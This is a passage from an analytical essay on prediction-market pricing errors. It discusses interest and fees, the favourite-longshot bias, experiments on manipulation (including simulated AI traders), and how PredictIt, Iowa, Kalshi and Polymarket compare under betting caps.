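If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere and the position earns 3.5%, waiting costs about half a percentage point a year. A trader who is certain that an event will not happen within four years will then pay up to 98.1 cents for No, so the price of Yes can stay as high as 1.9 cents without being corrected, compared with 14.5 cents if the position earned no interest. The table compares this with the bands from fees and longer waits, treating interest as if the venue paid it on the original stake.

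| Costs the trader faces | Band if the true chance is 50% | Band if the true chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's taker fee, settlement soon | 48.3 to 51.7 cents | 4.7 to 5.4 cents |
| PredictIt's fees on new money, settlement soon | 44.9 to 55.1 cents | 4.3 to 10.7 cents |
| Four-year wait, no interest or fees | 42.7 to 57.3 cents | 4.3 to 18.8 cents |
| Four-year wait, 3.5% interest, Kalshi's taker fee | 47.3 to 52.7 cents | 4.6 to 7.3 cents |
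| Ten-year wait, no interest or fees | 33.8 to 66.2 cents | 3.4 to 35.8 cents |

On these figures, paying interest on locked-up money affects a long-dated contract more than any plausible cut in fees. In Maresca's simulation with AI traders, interest also removed most of the effect that a long wait had on accuracy.

In practice, the venues pay interest on a position's current market value. Maresca describes a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price drop to 25. The trader then earns interest on $250 instead of $500, even if he or she eventually turns out to be right. Traders also can't count on today's rates lasting four years, because Polymarket pays the interest from its own treasury and reserves the right to limit the total.

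A venue may also collapse and take traders' money with it. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) includes this counterparty risk among the costs that reduce the value of contracts on Intrade and Betfair, two exchanges based outside the United States. Intrade stopped operating in 2013. If a trader sees a 1% chance each year of losing their money in a collapse, the highest price that would go uncorrected in the four-year example rises from 1.9 to 5.8 cents.

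Taxes can widen the band too, depending on how they treat losses. If a trader can deduct losses in full, a tax reduces gains and losses by the same share and leaves the break-even price unchanged. If the trader cannot deduct losses, a tax on winnings works like a commission. A 25% tax of this kind would create a band from 43 to 57 cents around a true probability of 50%, as wide as the band from a four-year wait without interest.

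Skilled traders may have better uses for their money than any of these calculations assume. Page and Clemen consider a trader who expects to make 2% per trade. Five trades in a row would earn more than 10%, which the trader gives up by leaving the money in a single long-dated contract. The people best able to correct a long-dated price may therefore be the least willing to tie up money in it. Page and Clemen offer this as one reason long-dated Intrade contracts stayed biased even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. People who bet for fun have a similar reason to avoid long-dated contracts, because they can't bet the same money again until the contract settles.

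A trader may also avoid a bet that would lose at a bad time, as the forum post *How to Interpret Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* discusses. For example, someone who bets against a recession would lose the stake in a recession, just when their job may be at risk. With contracts on transformative AI, money may also be worth less to the winner after the event than before it.

### Which way the price will err

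A no-trade band lets a price stay wrong but doesn't push it up or down. The actual price depends on the people who still want to trade.

In Whelan's example of an event with a true chance of 5%, traders' estimates ranged from about 0.25% to 9.75%. If their money were locked up for four years without interest, when it could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the most optimistic trader would pay at most 8.3 cents for Yes. The most sceptical would buy No only if Yes stood at 14.7 cents or more, so the two would never trade with each other. A trade at 16 cents would need a buyer of Yes who put the chance at nearly 19% and a buyer of No who put it below 2%. Both estimates would be badly wrong, and a newspaper would report a 16% chance for an event whose true chance is 5%.

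*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) nevertheless argues that waiting tends to push prices towards 50 cents, because the two sides have to commit unequal sums. When Yes costs 20 cents, a Yes buyer who expects to gain 2 cents earns 10% on the stake, while a No buyer who expects the same gain earns 2.5% on 80 cents. If both could earn 4% elsewhere before the contract settles, only the Yes buyer trades. Without those No buyers, the price of an unlikely event is too high. For a likely event, Yes is the more expensive side, so Yes buyers stay out and the price is too low.

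Page and Clemen reach the same conclusion by counting the traders who drop out. Suppose Yes costs 10 cents and money would grow by 10% elsewhere before settlement. Anyone who thinks Yes has a 1% to 11% chance stays out. That range extends nine points below the price but only one point above it. If opinions cluster around one central value, this normally removes more No buyers than Yes buyers, so the price rises. Page and Clemen proved this for short waits under certain conditions on the spread of opinions. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders with longer waits, and the price moved towards 50 cents whether the traders were risk-neutral or had logarithmic utility.

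Whelan's model is consistent with their analysis, although Whelan compares a commission on winnings to discounting, because both reduce the value of a win, and finds that the commission makes longshots cheaper. The commission applies only to the profit, whereas waiting reduces the value of the whole $1 payout, including the returned stake. A fee charged as a percentage of the purchase price leads to the same trading decisions as a delay, and in Whelan's model that fee makes longshots more expensive.

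The size of the effect is less certain than its usual direction. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to include traders with different attitudes to risk and the option of buying shares. In that version, an event with a 5% chance and a two-year wait should trade at about 11 cents, but the error in Maresca's simulated markets averaged less than one cent.

None of these models explains why anyone trades at the most extreme prices. If savings earn 5%, Page and Clemen's model allows no trades below about 5 cents or above about 95 in a contract with a year to run. They found such trades on Intrade, and suggest that some of the traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to use the price to send a message. The direction of the pricing error would then depend on which outcome those traders liked to bet on or wanted to promote.

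## Experiments on manipulation, time horizon and interest payments

Researchers can't easily tell from past prices how much a long wait for settlement distorts a market. Distant events are harder to predict, so their prices would be less accurate even if waiting cost traders nothing. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the wait by giving traders the same information in every market and changing only the settlement date.

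### Simulated markets with long and short waits

Maresca ran such an experiment with AI traders. Each market had ten traders, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each trader started with $10,000. The instructions gave half of them a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each privately saw the results of 200 random trials with that probability, so for a 5% event a trader would typically see between seven and thirteen successes. They traded through an order book for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one.

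Maresca ran 400 markets. The contracts settled in either four days or two years, and positions either earned interest at the safe rate or earned nothing, with 100 markets for each of the four combinations. The safe investment returned 8% over two years and the risky one 20% on average, but both returned almost nothing over four days.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
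|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading per market | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |
| Spread at the end (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the long wait raised the average error by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 6 points predicted by Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca calls the increase a bias, but it measures the size of errors regardless of their direction, so some of it could be noise rather than a consistent push towards 50 cents.

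Even this small effect depends on which price is used. Maresca's main figures are based on the price of the last trade. When the final error was measured from the midpoint of the bid-ask spread, the long wait raised it by only 0.40 points, which could be chance (p = 0.11), and interest had no statistically clear effect.

The longer wait had a much clearer effect on participation. Traders facing a two-year wait without interest put 17% of their wealth into contracts, compared with 75% when the wait was four days. Paying interest raised the share to 62%, but the final spread was still about twice as wide as in the four-day markets.

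Prices probably stayed accurate after most of the money had left because the traders largely agreed. After 200 trials, nearly all of them would have estimated the probability of a 5% event at between 2% and 9%, so hardly anyone had a reason to pay 11 cents for Yes. Opinions about an AI milestone can differ far more widely. A long wait could then drive away the sceptics who would otherwise hold the price down, and enthusiasts, who were absent from Maresca's markets, could push it up.

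The simulated traders also differ from people with savings. Their instructions described a two-year wait, but the simulation ended after ten rounds. No trader needed the money for rent, watched a position lose value for months or found a better bet halfway through. The instructions also stated the returns on other investments, which a casual bettor might never look up. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely bought contracts in pilot runs, but many real savers may resemble them. The simulation is a good reason to expect that interest would attract money to a real-money AI market, but it is weak evidence of how large the pricing error would be without interest.

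### Early experiments with quick recoveries

Maresca suggests that the extra money may do more to protect long-dated markets from manipulation than to improve their everyday accuracy. Experiments on manipulation are useful even where nobody suspects it, because the researcher puts an error of known size into a price and measures how long other traders take to remove it.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested manipulation at racetracks, where a horse's odds depend on the share of the money bet on it. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000, later cancelled them, and compared each horse with a similar one that had received no such bet. According to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20.

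The bets visibly moved the odds but had almost no net effect on how other people bet. Camerer concluded in a 1996 draft that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. In the published version, he suggests more cautiously that some bettors did make this mistake, and that the reactions of the others roughly offset theirs.

Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so the odds would have recovered even if nobody had reacted. The experiment therefore shows that a brief false signal didn't lead many others to copy the bet, but not that bettors would have corrected the odds if the $1,000 had stayed in. Races are also frequent and soon over, so regular bettors may broadly agree on a horse's odds. Such agreement is less likely for a contract on an AI breakthrough.

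*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money election market. During the 2000 US presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf made a series of random investments that added up to about 2% of all trading, and they left their money in. Prices jumped and typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours. On the TradeSports exchange in 2004, a single trader cut George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 points, and it recovered in less than an hour.

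The Iowa result is relevant to caps because nobody could invest more than $500 there, yet the other traders evidently had enough money to undo these shocks. But Iowa ran two markets that both depended on the candidates' vote shares, so anyone who saw one price jump could check it against the other. Most contracts on AI have no related market to compare. Rhode and Strumpf also made only 15 bets, too few to detect a small effect that lasted for weeks.

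### Paying people to distort a price

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the correct price and can pay some traders to move the market price. In a 2006 study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some participants earned more if the market price was higher. They made higher offers, but the other participants allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators. The manipulators chose how hard to push the price, so the experiment does not show how long prices take to recover from a shock of a given size.

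Hanson and Oprea's model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), in which informed traders respond to a known manipulator, could explain such results. But in a thin market on AI, traders may not be able to tell a manipulator from an employee with inside knowledge.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) challenged the view that markets withstand manipulation. In its experiment, well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort prices could make them uninformative and mislead the people who relied on them. A betting cap would have restrained these manipulators, but the experiment did not test one.

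It is also unclear how well laboratory markets work without manipulators. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to replicate a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, in which trading appeared to combine scattered information into an accurate price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter had built on that design. If prices are already inaccurate, finding that manipulators don't make them worse is weak evidence that a market can resist manipulation. The 2020 study did find reliable aggregation after changing some features of the market.

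Suspicion of manipulation alone can make a market's prices less useful. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of market prices and chose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation.

### Small shocks that lasted for two months

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a far larger experiment on 817 Yes-or-No markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points, or leave it alone.

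Traders in these markets bought from an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and raises it as people buy. In its simplest form, the program holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, and its price for Yes is

n / (n + y).

Suppose the program holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts, so the price is 50%. A trader pays 106 points, which the program converts into 106 new contracts of each kind. It then gives the trader Yes contracts until y × n is back to 1,000,000. The trader receives about 201 Yes contracts, the program keeps about 905 Yes and 1,106 No, and the price rises to 55%.

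Users could turn 100 points into a $1 donation to charity, so this shock would cost about $1. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which it would have cost more than $2.

The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the last figure. So more than half of an error that reflected no information was still in the price after two months. Averaging a thin market's price over a week or even a month would not have removed the error.

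Busier markets recovered faster. The table gives the share of the shock that disappeared within a week.

| Comparison | Busier or better-informed markets | Other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours, or none | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Question also on Metaculus, or not | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Number of traders above or below the median | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
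| Total volume above or below the median | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Recent trading mattered more than total trading since the market opened, and only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, only 37% of the shock had disappeared after a week. These comparisons are between markets that already differed, so they don't prove that adding traders would speed up the correction.

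In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a price shock can last for two reasons. People may treat the new price as evidence and move their own estimates towards it. If they adopt it completely, the price doesn't recover at all. Traders may also lack the money to reverse the shock. In one simulation, 11 traders with 100 points each and widely spread opinions reversed only about 40% of a 5-point shock, even though none of them learned from the price. With more traders, there was more money in the market and the price recovered more fully. A tight betting cap could have the same effect as small budgets if few people trade the contract.

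A simpler explanation is that correcting these prices paid almost nothing. In the example with 1,000 contracts of each kind, a trader certain that 50% was right could return the price to that level by spending about 95 points on No. The expected profit would be 5 points, worth a five-cent donation.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and prices again recovered only partly within a week. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the price change disappeared, compared with 51% in the original experiment. Real money therefore didn't noticeably speed up the recovery, though the sample was small and the stakes were still low.

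Neither experiment tested a market where correcting a 5-point error could earn hundreds of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi think shocks might last longer in such markets, because reversing them costs more and a large bet looks better informed. But the larger reward should also attract professional traders. The results apply most directly to small contracts on AI models and companies that settle within a year or two. The main experiment left out questions that would settle after 2025, because such markets are less typical of other platforms, so it didn't cover contracts on whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Rasooly and Rozzi acknowledge that prices on such distant questions may be easier to manipulate.

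### The missing experiment on caps

Nobody appears to have run otherwise identical prediction markets with different stake limits, which is the main gap in the causal evidence on caps. Comparing PredictIt with an uncapped exchange can't isolate the effect of caps, because the two also differ in fees, traders and the questions they list.

In a 2017 laboratory study, Page and Siemroth found that traders with larger endowments tended to buy more information, as Siemroth's theory would predict. This supports one step in the argument against caps, but it doesn't show how much a cap would change the price.

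The experiment closest to Manski's model is in Mantovani and Filippin's *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*. It put 440 people into markets of 11 and gave each person the same budget of 1,000 units of laboratory money. Participants each received a private hint and bet on whether an urn contained mostly blue marbles. For one urn, the hints implied an average belief of 29%, while Manski's rule predicts a price of 45.

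Closing prices were not significantly different from the average belief when participants traded continuously through an order book, as on Kalshi. Prices stayed closer to 50 when a single auction matched all orders at one price. So under the trading rules most like Kalshi's, equal budgets didn't produce the distortion that Manski's model predicts. A tight cap might still produce that distortion by making stakes equal. Stakes could differ in the laboratory because participants could choose to use only part of their budget.

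The order-book prices pointed to the wrong colour in 22% of trading periods. Participants moved their beliefs towards the price they had seen, and some became less sure of the answer even though their hints had revealed it. The same tendency could help a mistaken price last on Manifold.

Mantovani and Filippin also calculated, but did not test in a market, how a strict limit on quantity would affect prices if traders were risk-neutral. If each person could trade only one contract, and could sell only a contract they already owned, the predicted price for the same urn would fall from 45 to 34, closer to the average belief of 29. This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's argument that a limit on the number of contracts distorts prices less than a limit on money.

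## Real-money markets with small caps: the Iowa markets and PredictIt

With no experiment on caps to go by, the closest substitute is a comparison of two American markets that both had them, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt. Iowa's cap was the tighter one, so if a small cap were enough to spoil prices, Iowa's should have been at least as bad as PredictIt's. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, set out how the two differed at the time:

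| | Iowa | PredictIt |
|---|---|---|
| Betting cap | $500 per account, across all contracts | $850 per contract |
| Fees | $5 once, on deposit | 10% of profits, 5% of withdrawals |
| Smallest price step | 0.1 cent | 1 cent |
| Republican nomination market, 2016 | 4 candidates and "rest of field" | 21 candidates |
| Automated trading | Allowed | Not allowed |

### Iowa's record against the polls

Much of the Iowa markets' reputation comes from contracts on vote shares. A contract on a candidate who wins 44% of the vote pays 44 cents, so its price is a forecast of the vote share, not a probability of winning. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, matched 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with Iowa's closing prices on the last day of each poll. The price was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the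 time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average errors were 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls.

These markets were tiny. The 1988 market had 155 active traders, who traded $8,123 worth of contracts in total, and even in 2004 the total was only $46,237. Three-quarters of the active traders in 2000 were men, and a fifth came from Iowa. So a market with a low cap, little money and unrepresentative traders can still beat raw polls. Berg, Nelson and Rietz were directors of the Iowa markets, but their critics accept the figures.

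The dispute is about whether it is fair to compare markets with raw polls. A poll measures how people would vote today, and large leads early in a campaign usually shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, therefore turned each poll into a forecast. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they estimated how leads on that day had translated into votes in earlier elections, going back to 1952. This reduced the polls' average error from 4.46 points to 2.13, while the market's error was 2.41. The adjusted polls were closer to the result than the market on 55% of days, and on 63% when they were averaged over a week.

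Berg and colleagues had used raw polls because forecasters disagree about how to adjust them, and because many other subjects lack the long history needed to work out an adjustment. That is a reasonable defence of markets on new kinds of question, but it doesn't support the claim that Iowa's traders knew more about elections than someone who had studied old polls.

Iowa's contracts on who would win the popular vote, whose prices people quote as probabilities, did worse. Erikson and Wlezien converted the polls into a probability of victory for each day of the four elections from 1992 to 2004. This probability was closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. In 1996, the price missed by an average of 29 points and the poll-based probability by 8. More than 90 days before an election, the price stayed near 50 cents however one-sided the polls were. A trader who each day bought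 the contract that was underpriced according to the polls would have made a 15% profit.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts that prices will respond too little to evidence under a cap. The interest traders lose while waiting for a market to settle is too small to explain the pattern. At 4% a year, money grows by about 2% in 200 days, which might deter traders from correcting a 2-cent pricing error but not a 20-cent one.

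Still, the 656 days in the comparison amount to at most four independent tests, because all the daily prices in one campaign share a single outcome. In all four elections, the adjusted polls leaned on average towards the eventual popular-vote winner, and a bold forecast always looks better than a cautious one when the favourite wins. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) later wrote that a decisive test would need more elections with both polls and market prices. Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, tested Iowa's prices directly against outcomes. According to Stershic and Gujral's summary, prices appeared efficient shortly before settlement but showed signs of inefficiency at intermediate horizons.

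### Candidates whose prices add up to more than $1

Some pricing errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. Only one candidate can win an election, so all the candidates' prices should add up to no more than $1. Stershic and Gujral added up the daily closing prices on both venues during the 2016 campaign and counted the days on which the total was too high.

| Market | Days covered | Over $1.05 | Over $1.10 | Over $1.20 |
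|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, presidency | 782 | 717 | 640 | 433 |
| PredictIt, Republican nomination | 664 | 527 | 479 | 391 |
| PredictIt, Democratic nomination | 664 | 490 | 347 | 271 |
| PredictIt, winning party | 597 | 403 | 88 | 8 |
| Iowa, presidency | 707 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Iowa, Republican nomination | 176 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Iowa, Democratic nomination | 183 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The total stayed above $1.20 for 385 days in a row in PredictIt's presidential market, while in the Iowa markets it never stayed above $1.05 for more than four.

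On 6 April 2016, PredictIt's traders were bidding 60 cents for Hillary Clinton, 19 for Donald Trump, 14 for Ted Cruz, 13 for Bernie Sanders, 6 for John Kasich, 4 for Paul Ryan, 3 for Mitt Romney and 2 for Joe Biden. These bids add up to $1.21, so at least one was too high, but the total doesn't show which. Clinton's chance was 60% if her price is read directly as a probability, and about 50% if every price is divided by 1.21. Ryan, Romney and Biden weren't running, yet their contracts accounted for 9 of the 21 surplus cents. If most of the excess was in longshots like these, 60% was the better estimate. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) reviews earlier research that supports this interpretation, finding that markets give reasonable results for major races but consistently overprice extremely unlikely events.

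### Why traders left the excess alone

When the candidates' prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by selling every candidate, which on PredictIt meant buying No on each one. In the April example, the eight No contracts cost $6.79. At most one could lose, so together they would pay at least $7, for a sure profit of at least 21 cents before fees.

PredictIt charged its 10% on each winning contract separately and gave no credit for the losing one. Had Biden won, the other seven No contracts would have earned $1.19 between them and the fee would have been 11.9 cents, leaving 9.1 cents of the 21. If the candidates' prices add up to S and the cheapest costs m, the profit that a trader can count on from one contract of each kind is

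S − 1 − 0.10 × (S − m).

If the cheapest candidate costs 1 cent, a trader who sells every candidate is sure to at least break even only when S, the total of the prices, is $1.11 or more. Below that, the trader could lose money, so the total could stay up to 11 cents above $1 indefinitely. The calculation assumes the trader's money is already on PredictIt, so it leaves out the withdrawal fee.

Stershic and Gujral point out that PredictIt could have removed the problem while keeping its 10% rate by charging the fee on the combined profit from the whole set. Any total above $1 would then have been worth correcting.

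The cap also affected the two venues differently. A trader who bought No on all eight candidates in April 2016 had to hold the contracts until sale or settlement, and each one counted towards its $850 limit. The trader would reach the limit on Biden's contract first, because No cost 98 cents and $850 bought only 867 contracts. By adjusting the quantities slightly, the trader could raise the profit to 13 cents a set, or about $113 in all. After that, the trader could do nothing more about the excess, even if it remained.

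Iowa's exchange sold complete bundles, containing one contract on every outcome, for $1. If those contracts were selling separately for a total of $1.06, a trader could buy a bundle, sell its contracts and keep 6 cents. The trader then held no contracts and had the whole $500 available again, so they could repeat the trade until the prices no longer totaled more than $1. The "rest of field" contract made this safe by covering every candidate without a contract of their own. Iowa's cap therefore restricted bets on who would win but hardly restricted arbitrage. Berg and colleagues add that bundles make manipulation harder, since anyone who pushes up one candidate's price must also push down the others.

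### What linked margins changed

PredictIt reduced one of these obstacles in October 2015. Until then, traders paid in full for every contract, even when their bets partly offset each other. Under that rule, the April 2016 trade would have locked up $6.79 for seven months to earn 9.1 cents, a return of 1.3%. Under the new rule, called margin linking, PredictIt held only the maximum a trader could lose across all contracts in a market. Someone who had sold every candidate at a sure profit could lose nothing, so PredictIt immediately released their money and the guaranteed part of the profit.

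Price totals fell sharply in all three main markets around the time of the change. In a regression on 3,592 daily observations from eight PredictIt markets, Stershic and Gujral estimate that the profit from selling every candidate dropped by 54.7 cents per set, controlling for trading volume and the number of candidates. Because the rule changed for every market at once, the estimate may also reflect other campaign events that autumn. But the size and timing of the drop make locked-up money a convincing explanation for much of the earlier excess.

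After December 2015, the prices in the two nomination markets still added up to more than $1, but the profit from selling every candidate was generally close to zero after the fee. Traders had apparently reduced the excess until doing so was no longer profitable.

In PredictIt's market on the 2020 Democratic nomination, prices added up to more than $1.10 on 349 of 462 days between October 2018 and January 2020. After the fee, the profit from betting against every candidate exceeded 10 cents on only 14 of those days.

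### Why busier markets were worse

On PredictIt, heavier trading was associated with larger pricing errors, even though it should bring in more people able to correct a price. In Stershic and Gujral's regression, a tenfold increase in daily trading was associated with 2.4 cents more profit from selling every candidate. The pattern was clearest in the markets on who would become US secretary of state and secretary of defense, where the candidates' combined prices rose above $1 on the busiest days.

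One explanation is that news attracted inexperienced traders. PredictIt advertised online and accepted credit cards, whereas Iowa required a cheque or a wire transfer. The cap would make such an influx harder to absorb, because the few traders who knew how to profit from it would soon reach their betting limits. PredictIt's limit on the number of traders may have made this worse.

But the data may exaggerate the effect. Stershic and Gujral had to use each contract's closing price, and the last trades in two contracts may have been hours apart. When news lifts one candidate, the new high price and the rivals' out-of-date prices can add up to more than $1, even though nobody could have sold at all those prices at once. This would happen most on busy days. It can't explain excesses that lasted for a year, but it might account for an excess of 2 cents.

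The number of contracts had a stronger effect than volume. Each additional candidate was associated with 3.7 cents more profit from selling all the contracts. PredictIt's lowest price was 1 cent, so 15 candidates with no chance could add 15 cents to the total. Every extra candidate also meant another contract to trade by hand. PredictIt's market on the winning party had the same cap and fees as its market on the next president and depended on almost the same event, but had far fewer outcomes to price. The party market's total exceeded $1.20 on 8 days, compared with 433 days for the presidential market.

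### How much of this to blame on the cap

A small cap alone can't explain totals as high as PredictIt's, because Iowa's cap was smaller and its totals stayed near $1. The way PredictIt calculated its fee accounts for up to about 11 cents of the excess over $1. Before October 2015, much of the rest arose because traders had to pay in full for bets that offset one another. Long lists of candidates also added to the excess.

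The cap probably explains some of the profit that remained after the fee and the rule change. In the 2020 market on the Democratic nomination, selling every candidate would still have earned more than 5 cents a set on 136 days. Without a cap, a trader could have kept selling until that profit disappeared, but a PredictIt trader could make at most $85 on the best day in the 2020 markets. On this estimate, the cap accounts for several cents of profit per full set of candidates, though some traders may have decided that $85 wasn't worth the effort.

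These totals measure only whether prices are consistent with one another. If two candidates trade at 60 and 40 cents when their true chances are 80% and 20%, the prices add up to exactly $1 but both are badly wrong. In theory, a cap on stakes causes this kind of error, and Erikson and Wlezien believe they found it in Iowa. Iowa's totals therefore show that prices in a capped market can be consistent, but not whether the cap kept them too close to 50 cents.

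### The 93% score for PredictIt

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on Iowa, PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the 2024 election campaign. Their results appear to favour the capped venues. By their measure, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

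"Better than chance" means, in effect, that the price on the eve of the election implied a probability above 50% for the actual outcome. A contract at 51 cents and one at 99 cents both count as right if the event occurs, so the score depends heavily on how uncertain the questions are. A perfectly calibrated venue would score 93% if all its contracts traded at 93 cents and 67% if they all traded at 67 cents. The three venues could therefore have received the same scores even if every price had equalled the true probability.

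The venues listed different kinds of contracts. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many on niche questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these niche markets were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

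The mix of questions therefore explains the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket but not, on this evidence, all of PredictIt's lead. However, a type such as "election winner" can include both a state that one party is sure to win and one that is too close to call, and the venues didn't list the same races. Asterisk's *Behind the scenes* describes the same problem in forecasting tournaments, where scores that seem to measure skill largely reflect which questions forecasters had to answer.

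Kalshi rejected the ranking. Jack Such, who leads its media relations, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that calibration was the right test and that Kalshi did almost perfectly on it. Such speaks for the company, but his objection to the measure is sound. However, later studies of Kalshi and Polymarket found calibration errors.

Clinton replied that accuracy was less important to the paper than its finding that the venues priced the same presidential contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Good Authority also reports that the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. A total that is off by a cent or two may not leave traders a profit after fees and spreads. The unrelated price changes are harder to dismiss, because traders on all the venues were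 following the same campaign.

According to DL News, the researchers blamed Polymarket's low score partly on the lack of a cap, which lets one large trader move a market. But Polymarket and Kalshi performed about equally on similar types of question, so the score gives little support to that explanation.

### The same contracts with and without a cap

Crane and Strumpf compared prices for the same contests, which avoided the problem of different questions. In the national presidential race, from 7 October to 5 November 2024, PredictIt had the worst Brier score of the five betting sources, but it beat all three poll-based forecasts.

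| Source | Average chance for Trump | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 |
| Kalshi | 57% | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 |
| Poll-based models | 50 to 51% | 0.241 to 0.252 |

This reverses Clinton and Huang's ranking, but it rests on a single outcome. Because Trump won, the market that gave him the highest chance was bound to score best. If Kamala Harris had won with the same prices, PredictIt would have scored about 0.28, Kalshi 0.33 and Polymarket 0.35, and PredictIt, the capped market, would have looked the most accurate.

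The gaps between PredictIt and Kalshi were smaller in the other contests they shared. In Georgia and Wisconsin, which Trump also won, PredictIt scored 0.193 and Kalshi 0.182. In the Arizona and Ohio Senate races, PredictIt scored 0.119 and Kalshi 0.117. The Senate comparison is the fairest because a Democrat won in Arizona and a Republican in Ohio, so a general lean towards one party would have helped in one state and hurt in the other. The capped and uncapped venues were practically equal in that comparison, though it covers only two races.

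Crane and Strumpf attribute PredictIt's weaker result to the $850 cap. But PredictIt's fee could have kept the two presidential prices apart even without a cap. Suppose a trader bought Trump on PredictIt at 53 cents and No on Trump at Kalshi for 43 cents. The pair cost 96 cents and would pay $1 before fees, whoever won. But if Trump won, PredictIt would take 4.7 cents of the 47-cent profit, and the trader would lose 0.7 cents. Being allowed to bet more would not have made the trade worthwhile.

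Even after the fee, a trader who trusted Kalshi's 57%, was willing to take a risk and already had money on PredictIt could expect to make 1.3 cents on each 53-cent contract. The $850 cap limited that trader to 1,603 contracts and an expected profit of about $21. Someone depositing new money would have expected a loss after the withdrawal fee.

Crane and Strumpf also find that bets tracked party registration more closely on PredictIt than on Kalshi. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. On Kalshi in 2024, the corresponding gap was about 7 percentage points among casual traders and zero among those with more than 100 trades, who did most of the trading. Crane and Strumpf take this as a sign that the cap left PredictIt's prices more exposed to its traders' political loyalties.

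However, the two gaps are measured differently. PredictIt's data included each trader's registered party, while Crane and Strumpf had to infer a Kalshi trader's party from how the trader's neighbourhood voted. A Republican in a mostly Democratic area would count mainly as a Democrat, which makes any partisan gap on Kalshi look smaller than it is. The difference between the two gaps is consistent with harm from the cap, but some of it may come from the cruder Kalshi data.

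Prices close to $1 give clearer evidence that PredictIt's rules affected its forecasts. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier analysis of the 2020 election, in which Crane and Vinson tested whether a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts could have made money on PredictIt. The trader could have profited only on contracts that were nearly certain to pay, because PredictIt's fees and position limits kept their prices below $1. In uncertain contests, PredictIt's prices were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

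## Pricing errors where large stakes are allowed: Kalshi and Polymarket

If low caps were the main reason that PredictIt and the Iowa markets mispriced events, the errors should be smaller on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people can bet far more. Kalshi's old limit of $25,000 was about 30 times PredictIt's $850, and Polymarket's main exchange has no fixed cap. Researchers have found the favourite-longshot bias on both exchanges, though its size on Polymarket depends on how they average the trades.

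### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected the last price before closing for 46,282 Kalshi contracts and, where they could, the price on each of the ten days before that. Counting both sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices.

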